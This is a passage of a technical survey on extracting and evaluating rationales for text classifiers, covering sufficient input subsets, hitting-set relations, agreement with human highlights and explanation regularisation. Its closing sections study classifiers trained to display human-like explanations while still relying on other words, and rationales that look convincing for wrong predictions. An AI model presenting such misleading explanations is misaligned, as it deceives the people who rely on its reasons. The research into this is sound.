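Suppose two classifiers read the same court case about police violence. Paragraph A describes a beating, B summarises a medical report, and C gives the applicant's date of birth. One classifier predicts a violation if it sees either A or B, and the other only if it sees both. The table shows each classifier's predicted probability of a violation when it sees only some of the paragraphs.

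| Paragraphs kept | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| **A, B and C** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **A and B** | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **A and C** | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| **B and C** | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| **A** | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| **B** | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| **C** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The raw scores follow by subtraction. For A alone, sufficiency compares the full text with A, and comprehensiveness compares it with B and C.

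| Rationale | Score | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| **A** | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| **A and B** | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
| **A and B** | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |

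Paragraphs A and B are each sufficient on their own, so removing only A lowers the probability by just 0.05, and removing only B lowers it by 0.03. Someone who deleted one paragraph at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although deleting both lowers the probability by 0.85.

Highlighting A and B together avoids this mistake but hides the difference between the classifiers, because the combined highlight has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.85 for both. A method such as MaRC, which searches for a highlight that does well on both measures, would probably return A and B for either classifier.

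Importance scores for the separate paragraphs may not show whether the model needs both or only one. If blank text also gets a probability of 0.10, the Shapley values (the averages that Shapley sampling estimates) are 0.435 for A and 0.415 for B when either paragraph suffices, and 0.425 for each when both are needed. Camburu (2020) makes this point in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, using a review in which two words of praise get equal Shapley values, so a reader cannot tell whether the model needed both words or only one.

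### Searching for one set after another

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, introduced a search that can separate the two cases. It looks for "sufficient input subsets", or SIS, which are approximately minimal sufficient sets. The units can be words, pixels or paragraphs, and the search needs only the model's outputs:

1. Choose a threshold τ that the output must reach for the decision to count as unchanged.
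2. Starting with the full text, mask the unit whose loss leaves the output highest. Repeat this until no unit is left, and record the order.
3. Restore the units in reverse order, starting with the one that lasted longest, until the output reaches τ. The restored units form a set.
4. Mask that set and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining units. Stop when the remaining units no longer reach τ.

Suppose the threshold for the court case is 0.5. If either A or B suffices, the search first masks C, which leaves the probability at 0.95, and then B, which leaves it at 0.92. A is the last paragraph left and reaches the threshold alone, so the first set is {A}. With A masked, B and C still score 0.90, and a second sweep finds {B}. C alone scores 0.10, below the threshold, so the search stops. If both A and B are needed, the search again masks C first, but A alone scores 0.20. Restoring B raises the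 score to 0.95, so the only set is {A, B}.

However, the outcome depends on the threshold. At 0.91, the classifier that accepts either paragraph yields only {A}, because B and C together fall just short. At 0.94, neither paragraph is enough alone, so the search returns {A, B}, as if both were needed. Whether two passages count as alternatives or joint parts therefore depends partly on how much confidence the explanation must preserve.

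After the output drops below the threshold, it can recover as masking continues. Stopping at the first drop might be quicker, but Carter and colleagues show an image of a handwritten 9 for which it would have produced a much larger set than the full sweep did.

The search guarantees that removing any one unit from a set takes the output below τ, because it has already tried every such removal and found that even the least harmful one left too little. It also guarantees that masking all the sets together takes the output below τ, unless they cover the entire text, because it continues until this happens.

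This does not guarantee the smallest possible sets. The search tries only one sequence of removals, so it can miss a smaller set elsewhere. The set it returns may even contain a smaller sufficient set, because removing two units together sometimes preserves a decision that removing either one alone would change. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) distinguish sets that cannot be reduced further from sets of the smallest possible size in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. For example, if A suffices alone, and B and D suffice only together, then neither {A} nor {B, D} can lose a unit, but only {A} has the smallest possible size.

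Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even when a fixed filler replaces everything outside the set. No known method solves every case efficiently, and trying all combinations of 60 paragraphs would take more than 10¹⁸ runs.

SIS requires far less computation, but still a lot on long texts. One sweep over p units takes p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model, which is 10,585 runs for a 145-word beer review and about 3.9 million for a court case of 2,800 tokens. Each additional set requires another sweep over the remaining units. Using paragraphs as units cuts the first sweep to 1,830 runs for a 60-paragraph case, but every set then consists of whole paragraphs.

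Carter and colleagues also describe general cases in which the search correctly separates alternatives from joint parts. Suppose a model contains several detectors, each of which reads its own group of words and reaches the threshold only if the whole group is present, and no two groups share a word. If the model outputs the highest of the detectors' values, it works like a logical OR, and SIS returns each group as a separate set. If it outputs the lowest, it works like a logical AND, and SIS returns one set that contains all the groups.

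The search returns nothing if uninformative input already reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues think this is reasonable, since it is unclear which part of a text would be responsible for a default decision. For example, if a classifier predicts "no attack" for blank text, the search would find no sufficient set for a harmless comment.

### What the search found in beer reviews

The main test on text used LSTM networks that predicted a beer's ratings for aroma, appearance and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. To mask a word, Carter and colleagues replaced its embedding with the average of all word embeddings. This changed the predictions less than replacing it with zeros or a padding token, or deleting the word. For aroma, they counted a predicted rating of at least 0.85 as strongly positive and one of at most 0.45 as strongly negative.

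Most reviews yielded only one or two sets. The median set for aroma covered 3.9% of a review, and the largest covered 17.3%. For comparison, the researchers ranked the words with other methods and added them in that order until the prediction reached the same threshold.

| Method | Median share of the review | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| **SIS** | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| **Masking each word once** | 5.1% | 18.3% |
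| **LIME** | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| **Integrated gradients** | 7.7% | 89.7% |

The comparison favours SIS because it tests each removal on the remaining text, while the other methods fix their rankings in advance. Masking each word once came close to SIS, so much of its advantage over LIME and integrated gradients may come from measuring the effect of the same mask that the threshold test uses.

The sets also differed between networks. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns, and it predicted aroma ratings about as accurately as the LSTM. But sets from one network were usually not enough for the other. The convolutional network often needed only general praise such as "delicious", while the LSTM more often relied on combinations such as "complex aroma". In 22 cases, the word "budweiser" alone was enough for one or the other network to predict a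 strongly negative rating. Like "Iran" in the film review, it is a faithful rationale but a rather implausible one, since a brand name doesn't describe a smell.

Annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews. Carter and colleagues gave the LSTM only those sentences and measured the change in its predicted rating, which is the raw sufficiency score with its sign reversed. The results varied widely, and the marked sentences often failed to preserve the decision. In one review the rating barely moved, but in another it fell from 0.928 to about 0.624, far below the threshold. SIS words tended to lie inside the marked sentences when those sentences preserved the rating (correlation 0.49).

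Carter and colleagues conclude that the LSTM often relied on different words from the ones people considered relevant. The correlation supports this, but both measurements used the same filler, so part of the pattern could come from the network's response to masked text. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* warns that repeated searches for small sets may make this problem worse.

Carter and colleagues also ran a more independent test, on 422 networks that predict whether a particular protein will bind to a DNA sequence. SIS matched the proteins' already known typical binding patterns significantly better than the competing methods did. However, most of the sequences had only one sufficient set, so this tested whether SIS finds the right units, not whether it separates alternatives correctly.

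### Sets that overlap

Because SIS masks each set before it looks for the next, it can't find two sets that share a word. Camburu illustrates this with the review "Tastes good, refreshing." and an invented rule-based model. The model looks for a word that names an aspect of the beer, such as "tastes", and for nearby words of praise or criticism. "Good" and "refreshing" each give taste a score of 0.6, and having both does not raise the score. The review therefore has two minimal sufficient sets, "Tastes, good" and "Tastes, refreshing".

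Suppose the search finds "Tastes, good" first and masks "Tastes". "Refreshing" then no longer refers to any aspect, so the score falls to zero and the search stops without reporting "Tastes, refreshing". Its guarantee still holds, because masking the set it found did change the decision. The guarantee means that the remaining text is not enough, but not that the search found every alternative. The evidence for the Danish bridge has the same structure, with the opening year in place of "Tastes".

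Overlapping sets can also become extremely numerous. If a classifier needs any three of six equally good pieces of evidence, the number of minimal sufficient sets is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

and each piece belongs to ten of them. SIS would return two sets of three, which is readable but conceals that the pieces are interchangeable. If the classifier needs any ten of twenty pieces, there are 184,756 sets. Carter and colleagues kept their sets separate for this reason, to limit both the computation and the number of sets a person has to read.

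Even a complete list can contain misleading entries, because masking can create alternatives as well as reveal them. In Camburu's review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the rule-based model judges taste by the first "amazing". But if a program masks that word and "smell", the second "amazing" becomes the praise closest to "Tastes", and the model gives the same score. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore form a minimal sufficient set, although the model did not connect them in the full review.

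### Sets that preserve a decision and sets that change it

Changing sets make overlapping alternatives easier to find. A changing set is a set of units whose removal changes the decision, and it is minimal if removing only part of it would not. When either A or B suffices in the court case, the minimal sufficient sets are {A} and {B}, and the only minimal changing set is {A, B}. When both are needed, the only minimal sufficient set is {A, B}, and the minimal changing sets are {A} and {B}.

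This reversal is part of a general rule. Every minimal sufficient set shares at least one unit with every minimal changing set, and contains only the units it needs to do so. The same is true with the two kinds exchanged. In mathematical terms, the sets of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this for classifiers that can be written in formal logic in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, which builds on work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

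Every sufficient set must share at least one unit with every changing set. If a sufficient set shared no unit with some changing set, removing the changing set would leave the entire sufficient set in place, so the decision should stay the same. This contradicts the definition of a changing set, whose removal alters the decision.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. A classifier with three on/off features outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on or if feature 3 is on, and otherwise 0. When only feature 1 is on, the output is 0. It stays 0 as long as features 2 and 3 stay off, so {2, 3} is the only minimal sufficient set. Switching on either of them changes the output, so the minimal changing sets are {2} and {3}. Feature 1 belongs to none of these sets. The example fits a general rule, stated in *Logic-Based Explainability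 in Machine Learning* (2022), that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal changing set.

A program can use the relation to list every sufficient set, including those that overlap. For "Tastes good, refreshing.", removing "Tastes" changes the decision, so every sufficient set must contain that word. The program then tests "Tastes" alone, which doesn't preserve the decision. Removing "good" and "refreshing" together therefore changes the decision, so every sufficient set must also contain at least one of them. "Tastes, good" and "Tastes, refreshing" both meet these requirements and preserve the decision. No other minimal combination does, so the list is complete.

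All of this requires monotonicity, meaning that adding units to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Language often breaks this rule. For example, a classifier might label "Not great but moving" as positive, along with "great" alone and "moving" alone, but label "not great" as negative. Then "great" is a minimal sufficient set, but adding "not" makes it insufficient. Removing "moving" from the full text leaves "not great but", which changes the label even though the sufficient set "great" does not contain "moving". The hitting-set relation therefore fails, and a program that relied on it would miss one of the two sufficient sets.

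Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter definition, under which a set is sufficient only if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. Fixing more features leaves fewer possibilities, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added. A changing set is one that allows some change of values to alter the decision. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) extends the relation to sets that preserve a decision with a certain probability, and its proof also depends on monotonicity.

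The strict definition suits tables with a few columns better than documents. If any words could replace the rest of a review, almost no phrase would be sufficient, because the new words could reject or reverse it. Limiting the permitted changes makes the definition more practical, but the proofs it requires are still feasible only for fairly small networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked sets from heuristic methods against all small changes to the other features and found that most were not sufficient. For a large text classifier, the hitting-set relation is therefore better used to suggest further sets to try than to prove that a list is complete.

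### Reasons for other labels and other aspects

Minimal sufficient sets leave out evidence against a decision, along with any evidence that only offsets it. Camburu gives the example "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." The rule-based model adds 1 for the appearance and 0.6 for the smell and subtracts 0.6 for the taste, for a total of 1. The only minimal sufficient set is "amazing, appearance". It preserves the score, but it doesn't show a reader that the bad taste lowered the score and the good smell made up for it.

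A class-wise rationale can show evidence against a label as well as for it. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue that a single selection does not capture the pros and cons of a decision. They train a separate selection for each class, using three players per class that compete to find the evidence. A positive review can then have a factual rationale, which supports the true label, and a counterfactual one, which is evidence against it. In tests on sentiment classification, they report that both kinds of rationale were consistent with what people selected, which is evidence of plausibility.

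When a model labels a review positive, a passage that supports "negative" may explain why the model was not more confident, but it doesn't explain why the model chose the label, so it is not an alternative to the passage that supports "positive". Combining the two into one highlight would be especially confusing, because a reader could not tell which words counted for the decision and which against it. Zheng and colleagues propose gathering evidence for every label before predicting one, which would also require keeping the evidence for each label separate.

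Aspect-wise rationales each explain a separate prediction, so they are neither alternatives nor joint parts. Carter and colleagues show a beer review with one sufficient set for aroma, one for appearance and one for palate, each from its own network. If a phrase such as "smooth and creamy" affected two of the ratings, it could appear in both rationales without making either redundant. Similarly, a classifier that predicts violations of two rights needs a rationale for each, and each rationale may contain alternatives or joint parts.

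### Completeness and readability

A complete explanation would account for every way the text could have produced the label. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes such a definition from earlier work in logic, where the "complete reason" for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For the court case, the complete reason is "A or B" if either passage is sufficient alone and "A and B" if both are needed, a difference that a combined highlight does not show.

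A short rule can sometimes replace a long list without leaving out any set. The two sets in Camburu's review reduce to "Tastes, with good or refreshing", and the twenty sets in the earlier example reduce to "any three of these six". But a real classifier may weight its evidence unequally and respond to odd combinations, and then no short rule would cover every set. A complete list would be so long that few people would read it, and a shorter one would leave out some of the reasons.

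How much to leave out should depend on what the reader wants to do. Li and colleagues say that one evidence group is enough in practice to verify a claim, which makes sense because a second proof does not make the claim any truer. Someone contesting a decision needs the alternatives, because refuting one sufficient set achieves nothing if another remains. A developer looking for shortcuts the model has learned needs them too. If a review contains both "awful smell" and "budweiser", the first set extracted might be sensible, and the brand name might appear only in the second.

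For most readers, a few separate sets of passages are probably the best compromise, as long as the display makes clear how the passages relate and that other sets may exist. Otherwise, people who judge the passages one at a time may reject two passages that are adequate only together, or assume that two passages are both needed when either would be enough.

If two fragments together preserve the classifier's decision, checking how they are related takes two more runs, one on each fragment alone. If both preserve the decision, they are alternatives, and if neither does, they are joint parts. If only one does, the other is unnecessary for the label, though it may still raise the classifier's confidence. For a highlight with ten fragments, testing every smaller combination takes 1,022 runs, about a tenth of what SIS needs for one sweep over the words of an average beer review.

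## Measuring how convincing rationales are to people

Researchers measure plausibility either by comparing the extracted text with text that annotators marked beforehand, or by asking people to rate the extracted text or guess the label from it. Comparison is cheaper because researchers can reuse one set of annotations for any number of methods. Sun notes that agreement with human highlights is a common stand-in for plausibility, and that, because of the cost, researchers often ask people to judge only a small sample of explanations.

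### Agreement with human highlights

Suppose an annotator reads the review "A dull plot, and the jokes are not funny" and marks "A dull plot" and "not funny", which is five of the nine words. An extraction method ranks the words, from most to least important, as "funny", "dull", "not", "are", "plot", "jokes", "A", "the", "and". It highlights the first four, so its rationale is the fragments "dull" and "are not funny". The table gives the method's scores on this example for five common measures.

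| Measure | How it works | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Token F1** | Combines precision P (the share of highlighted words that the annotator marked) and recall R (the share of marked words that the method highlighted) as 2PR/(P + R) | P = 3/4 and R = 3/5, so F1 = 0.67 |
| **Overlap-based F1** | Counts fragments instead of words. Two fragments match if they share more than half of the words they cover together | "are not funny" matches "not funny" (2/3), but "dull" does not match "A dull plot" (1/3), so F1 = 0.50 |
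| **Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** | Extends the highlight down the ranking one word at a time, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve | Precision is 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7 as the ranking reaches each marked word, for an average of 0.90 |
| **R-precision** | Takes the top k words, where k is the number the annotator marked, and computes their precision | Four of the top five, or 0.80 |
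| **Cohen's kappa** | Corrects agreement for chance: (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) | (6/9 − 40/81)/(1 − 40/81) = 0.34 |

*ERASER* uses the first three measures. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) preferred mean R-precision, which is R-precision averaged over all texts, for court cases divided into paragraphs. Their methods selected different numbers of paragraphs, which affects F1, whereas R-precision scores every method on the same number. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) uses kappa to compare language models' highlights with human ones.

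None of these scores means much without a baseline. On a long text, a random ranking of the words has an AUPRC about equal to the share of words that the annotators marked. An AUPRC of 0.30 is therefore poor if they marked 30% of the words, but good if they marked 5%.

Which method scores better can also depend on the measure. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT classifiers on HateXplain, a set of social media posts in which three annotators per post highlighted the words behind their labels. With one training method, classifiers that learned from the words most annotators had marked scored 0.141 on overlap-based F1 and 0.745 on AUPRC. Those that learned from the words at least one annotator had marked scored 0.495 on F1 and 0.239 on AUPRC.

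### Whose highlights

Annotators' highlights are a firmer standard when the annotators agree with each other. *ERASER* gives average kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six of its datasets. For three of the six, including the film reviews, the figures compare each annotator with a majority that includes the annotator's own vote, which inflates agreement. For the other three, members of the *ERASER* team marked a sample of the texts themselves and compared the results with the existing highlights. On film reviews, individual annotators had a recall of 0.989 against the majority but a precision of only 0.693, so they marked nearly everything in the majority highlight and much else. On HateXplain, agreement on the highlights was 0.49 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

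The instructions given to annotators also affect recall. In the original film review data, human highlights cover 11.3% of the words by Carton and colleagues' count, because the annotators were not told to mark all the evidence. *ERASER* collected new highlights for its test reviews and did ask for all the evidence, and these highlights cover about 31% of the words. A method that selected exactly the words highlighted under the original instructions could have perfect recall against those highlights but a recall of about 0.36 against the new ones.

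Annotators can also choose the same label for different reasons. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) gives examples from a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one pair, every annotator answered yes, but they hardly agreed on what to highlight (alpha 0.08).

For another pair, the highlights agreed better (0.43), but the annotators split almost evenly among the three labels. The first sentence called something a metaphor and the second called it a simile. One annotator reasoned that all metaphors are similes, and another that the two are different figures of speech. Their highlights could be identical, because a highlight marks the words someone based their reasoning on without recording the reasoning itself.

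### When either of two passages would do

Agreement scores become misleading when a text contains several adequate rationales. In the earlier review, the "dull plot" at the start and the "tedious ending" at the end are each enough to show that the review is negative. One annotator marks the first phrase, another marks the second, and a third marks both. The table gives the token F1 of three possible rationales under different ways of combining these annotations.

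| Standard | "dull plot" | "dull" and "tedious" | Both phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Union (words that any annotator marked)** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| **Intersection (words that all annotators marked)** | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| **Average over the three annotators** | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| **Best match with any one annotator** | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

When scored against the union of the annotators' rationales, a method that returns only "dull plot" has a recall of only one half, although the phrase would convince most readers. A worse selection, one word from each phrase, scores just as well, as with the merged evidence for the Danish bridge. A majority vote gives the same result as the union here, because two of the three annotators marked each phrase. The intersection is empty, even though all three annotators chose sensible passages.

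Best match solves this problem but creates others. Adding annotators can raise the score and never lowers it, and agreement with a careless annotator counts as much as agreement with a careful one. Best match also gives no credit for a good passage that nobody marked. A sensible compromise is to measure precision against the union and recall against the best-matching annotator. Precision shows whether the method selected anything that no annotator marked, and recall shows whether it found at least one complete rationale. In the example, "dull plot" gets 1 on both, while "dull" and "tedious" get a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

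Chalkidis and colleagues ran into this problem. A legal expert marked every paragraph that supported the applicants' allegations, but observed that part of a selection could also justify the allegations. The researchers conclude that an incomplete set of paragraphs "may still be a convincing explanation" and that only a study with people could settle the matter, but they lacked the resources for one.

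Kamp and colleagues compared the union of annotators' rationales with their intersection on HateXplain. The union had better sufficiency for all four models, and training on it mostly gave better results. They recommend collecting several people's views rather than relying on one annotator, who may mark too little. However, the union is at least as long as the intersection, and longer rationales tend to have better sufficiency anyway.

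Muscato and colleagues also tried to preserve annotators' disagreement by giving each word a graded value instead of a yes or no. On HateXplain, a classifier trained to match these values had an AUPRC of 0.798, compared with 0.764 for the union and 0.753 for the majority. On Portuguese comments about politicians, where annotators agreed more (alpha 0.62), the majority did best, scoring 0.831 compared with 0.814 for graded values. Each result comes from one random seed, but the pattern makes sense because graded values add little when annotators mostly mark the same words.

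Combining everyone's rationales can also hide differences between groups. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) therefore compares models' rationales with those of each group of annotators separately. It uses only texts that all groups labelled the same way, because people who disagree about the label will naturally mark different words.

### Asking people to judge or use a rationale

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH, their method of training a second classifier on highlights alone, by replacing that classifier with people. They drew 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC texts, and showed each rationale to three crowdworkers. The workers guessed the label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer and the average readability.

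| Rationale | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human highlight** | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| **Random stretch** | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| **Random words** | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| **Lei and colleagues, one stretch** | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| **Lei and colleagues, top words** | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
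| **FRESH, one stretch** | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| **FRESH, top words** | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

People clearly found connected text easier to read. But a random stretch of a film review was about as readable as a human highlight, so readability doesn't measure relevance. Accuracy is more informative, as long as there is a random baseline. FRESH's 92% on film reviews is only 8 points above the 84% for a random stretch, which was high because film reviews often repeat their verdict.

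On MultiRC, where a question's answer depends on particular sentences, FRESH's best result was only four points higher than that of a random stretch of text, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 100 texts. Human highlights scored 18 points higher than FRESH, so extraction had much more room to improve there. Workers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On MultiRC, those who saw a single stretch from Lei and colleagues' model were slightly more confident than those who saw one from FRESH (2.90 against 2.78), but their accuracy was 12 points lower.

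Extraction methods usually favour short rationales, on the assumption that people find them easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* using LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that can extract rationales of any chosen length. They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and extracted 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each. For comparison, they selected random words of the same total length, keeping some neighbouring words together. Nobody saw the same review twice, since a person who saw several versions could have pieced the review together. The 110 crowdworkers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

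When people saw 10% of a review, they guessed its label correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time from random words. At 40%, their F1 scores were 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random words. Accuracy levelled off at about that length, whereas most earlier studies had extracted 10% to 30% of the same reviews. People may have done worse with very short rationales because these lose context. Shen and colleagues show one that contains "life-affirming" without the "not" before it.

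The study supports the conclusion that the shortest rationales were no better than random text, but not that they were worse, because the significance test reported with the two accuracies compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. Shen and colleagues also caution that they used one dataset and one extraction method. A rationale containing 40% of the text is a few hundred words long for a film review, but would be far too long to serve as a highlight for a court case.

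Having people guess the label from a passage is a human version of the sufficiency test. It shows whether the passage conveys the label, but not whether the classifier relied on it. Using only correctly classified reviews also leaves out the mistakes that people most need explained. However, a rationale can get full credit for containing one of several adequate passages, which agreement scores often don't allow.

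### How human highlights score on the model's own tests

Carton and colleagues measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human highlights on six datasets with four kinds of classifier, and the results were uneven. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. A method that extracted exactly what the annotators highlighted would get the same middling scores, which suggests that human highlights may not be a good standard for what models should extract.

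Some scores were low because annotators failed to mark all the relevant text. To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, they marked a sentence that gave the release date but not the album's name. The reversed sufficiency score, where 1 is best, was 0.005. In a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, they marked only one. The marked attack was sufficient by itself, but removing it had almost no effect because the other remained, so comprehensiveness was 0.001.

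Other low scores were due to the classifier. In one example, a man "sits" on a couch in the text but is "laying" on it in the claim to check. Annotators marked only these two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. Removing them changed RoBERTa's output almost completely (comprehensiveness 0.999), but the two words alone were not enough for the classifier (reversed sufficiency 0.002) because it had not learned that they conflict.

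Even the annotators' instructions were a poor predictor of the scores. Highlights in film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness for RoBERTa, although the annotators had not tried to mark everything. Similarly, in Carter and colleagues' beer reviews, the sentences that people had marked were often not enough to preserve the network's rating.

Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard". This is true for faithfulness, because annotators mark what should matter to a classifier rather than what actually did. Human highlights are still useful as a standard for plausibility, since a low sufficiency score does not make "sits" and "laying" any less convincing to a reader. But the missing album title and the second attack are defects by either standard, and checking annotations for such defects before using them would improve both kinds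 of evaluation.

### Training a classifier towards human highlights

If a classifier relies on words that people find irrelevant, a developer can try to change the classifier. The usual method, explanation regularisation, adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the model's importance scores and the human highlight)

The weight λ sets how much the highlights count. The importance scores are often attention weights because they are quick to compute at every training step.

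Kamp and colleagues applied this method to the attention weights in the last layer of their four small models, on 14 tasks built from six datasets. Average performance rose on 6 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The gains were consistent across repeated runs on 5 of those tasks for BERT, but on only 3 for Pythia, 2 for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. BERT gained most when detecting arguments about topics that were not in its training data, where its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

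They had expected highlights with good sufficiency to be the most useful for training, but the results did not support this, so a developer cannot use sufficiency to predict which annotations will help. When Jain and colleagues trained FRESH's selector on human highlights, performance improved slightly on medical abstracts and not at all on MultiRC.

Resck and colleagues leave importance scores out of training altogether. They give the classifier the human highlight as a separate short text, along with a few random selections of words from the same original. If g is the classifier's raw score for the correct class, their additional loss is

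−log [exp(g(human highlight)) / Σ exp(g(selection))]

where the sum covers the human highlight and the random selections. Suppose the human highlight scores 2 and two random selections score 0.5 and 0. The loss is then 0.31, whereas it would be 1.10 if all three scored the same. The classifier can therefore reduce the loss by responding more strongly to the words that people marked than to other words.

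The full objective is w₁ × (ordinary loss) + w₂ × (additional loss), with weights that add up to 1. Resck and colleagues use an optimisation program that tries many combinations of weights and produces a range of classifiers, from the most accurate to the most plausible. They trained 30 classifiers on HateXplain using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For the one with the most plausible explanations, AUPRC rose by 1.1 points and accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 84.8%. About half of the texts already had a perfect AUPRC, and the gain on the rest was 3.3 points.

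They repeated the experiment with three models on three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations, accuracy changed by less than one point, sometimes increasing, and AUPRC rose by 0.4 to 2.5 points. The exception was a simple word-count model on HateXplain, which gained 7.0 points of AUPRC but lost 9.4 points of accuracy.

Plausibility seems to improve with little loss in classification performance, but the improvement is small. For film reviews, the reported gains were less than one point and imply that AUPRC started at about 11%, roughly what a random ranking would get if annotators marked 11.3% of the words. Resck and colleagues also picked the classifiers for this comparison by hand from a plot of test results, which probably makes the trade-off look slightly better than it would on new texts.

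### Better reasons or a better appearance

Such training may teach a classifier to display acceptable words while it continues to rely on others. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about systems built to persuade applies here. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tested this possibility by training classifiers so that the scores from one scoring method matched human highlights, then examining the classifiers with other methods. If the classifiers had come to rely on the highlighted words, all the methods should have shown it.

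They trained a version of RoBERTa on film review sentences, with 15 random seeds for each setting. The table shows how well four scoring methods ranked human-marked words above the rest, where 50 is chance. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and DecompX traces each token's contribution through the whole network. "Required" means training had to bring the difference from the human highlights close to its minimum.

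| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input-times-gradient | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No human highlights** | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 |
| **Top-layer attention guided** | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| **Attention rollout guided** | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| **Attention rollout guided, match required** | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 |

Guiding the top layer's attention made it look much more human but left the other three scores almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network's reliance on implausible words had shifted to lower layers, where the training loss did not measure it. The classifiers became slightly better on reviews from other sources, with F1 on full film reviews rising from 91.0 to 93.1. Given the shift to lower layers, this improvement can't be good evidence that they had learned better reasons. The same doubt applies to the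 gains that Kamp and colleagues found, because they too guided only the last layer's attention.

Real change was possible when the researchers guided attention rollout and required a close match. All four scores rose, but F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original task and from 91.0 to 89.6 on full film reviews. Relying on the words that people mark made the classifier worse, presumably because other words also carry useful information.

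Resck and colleagues answer the objection by saying that their method never adjusts the explanation. It changes how the classifier responds to words, and the scores from LIME, which is not used in training, then reflect that change. The distinction is fair, because LIME computes its scores from the classifier's predictions, whereas a network can change its attention weights without changing its predictions. The results were similar with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

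Their evidence of faithfulness is weaker. Sufficiency improved in most combinations, by as much as 0.40, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. But the additional loss trains the classifier on isolated highlights and random selections of words, so it may just have become better at handling short fragments. That would improve sufficiency even if the way it classifies complete texts had not changed.

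Another approach is to train for plausibility and faithfulness together. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains a selector and a classifier jointly, with separate losses for accuracy, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and agreement with human highlights. On the paper's summary scale, where higher is better, training for faithfulness without human highlights scored 0.92 on faithfulness and 0.36 on plausibility. Adding the highlights raised plausibility to 0.99 and lowered faithfulness only to 0.88.

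These averages hide a serious problem. *REFER* reports that when the classifier predicted the wrong label, its rationales still agreed well with human highlights but scored low on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The paper takes this to mean that the classifier was not relying strongly on the highlighted words in those cases. A user shown such a rationale would see a sensible-looking reason for a mistake that had some other cause.

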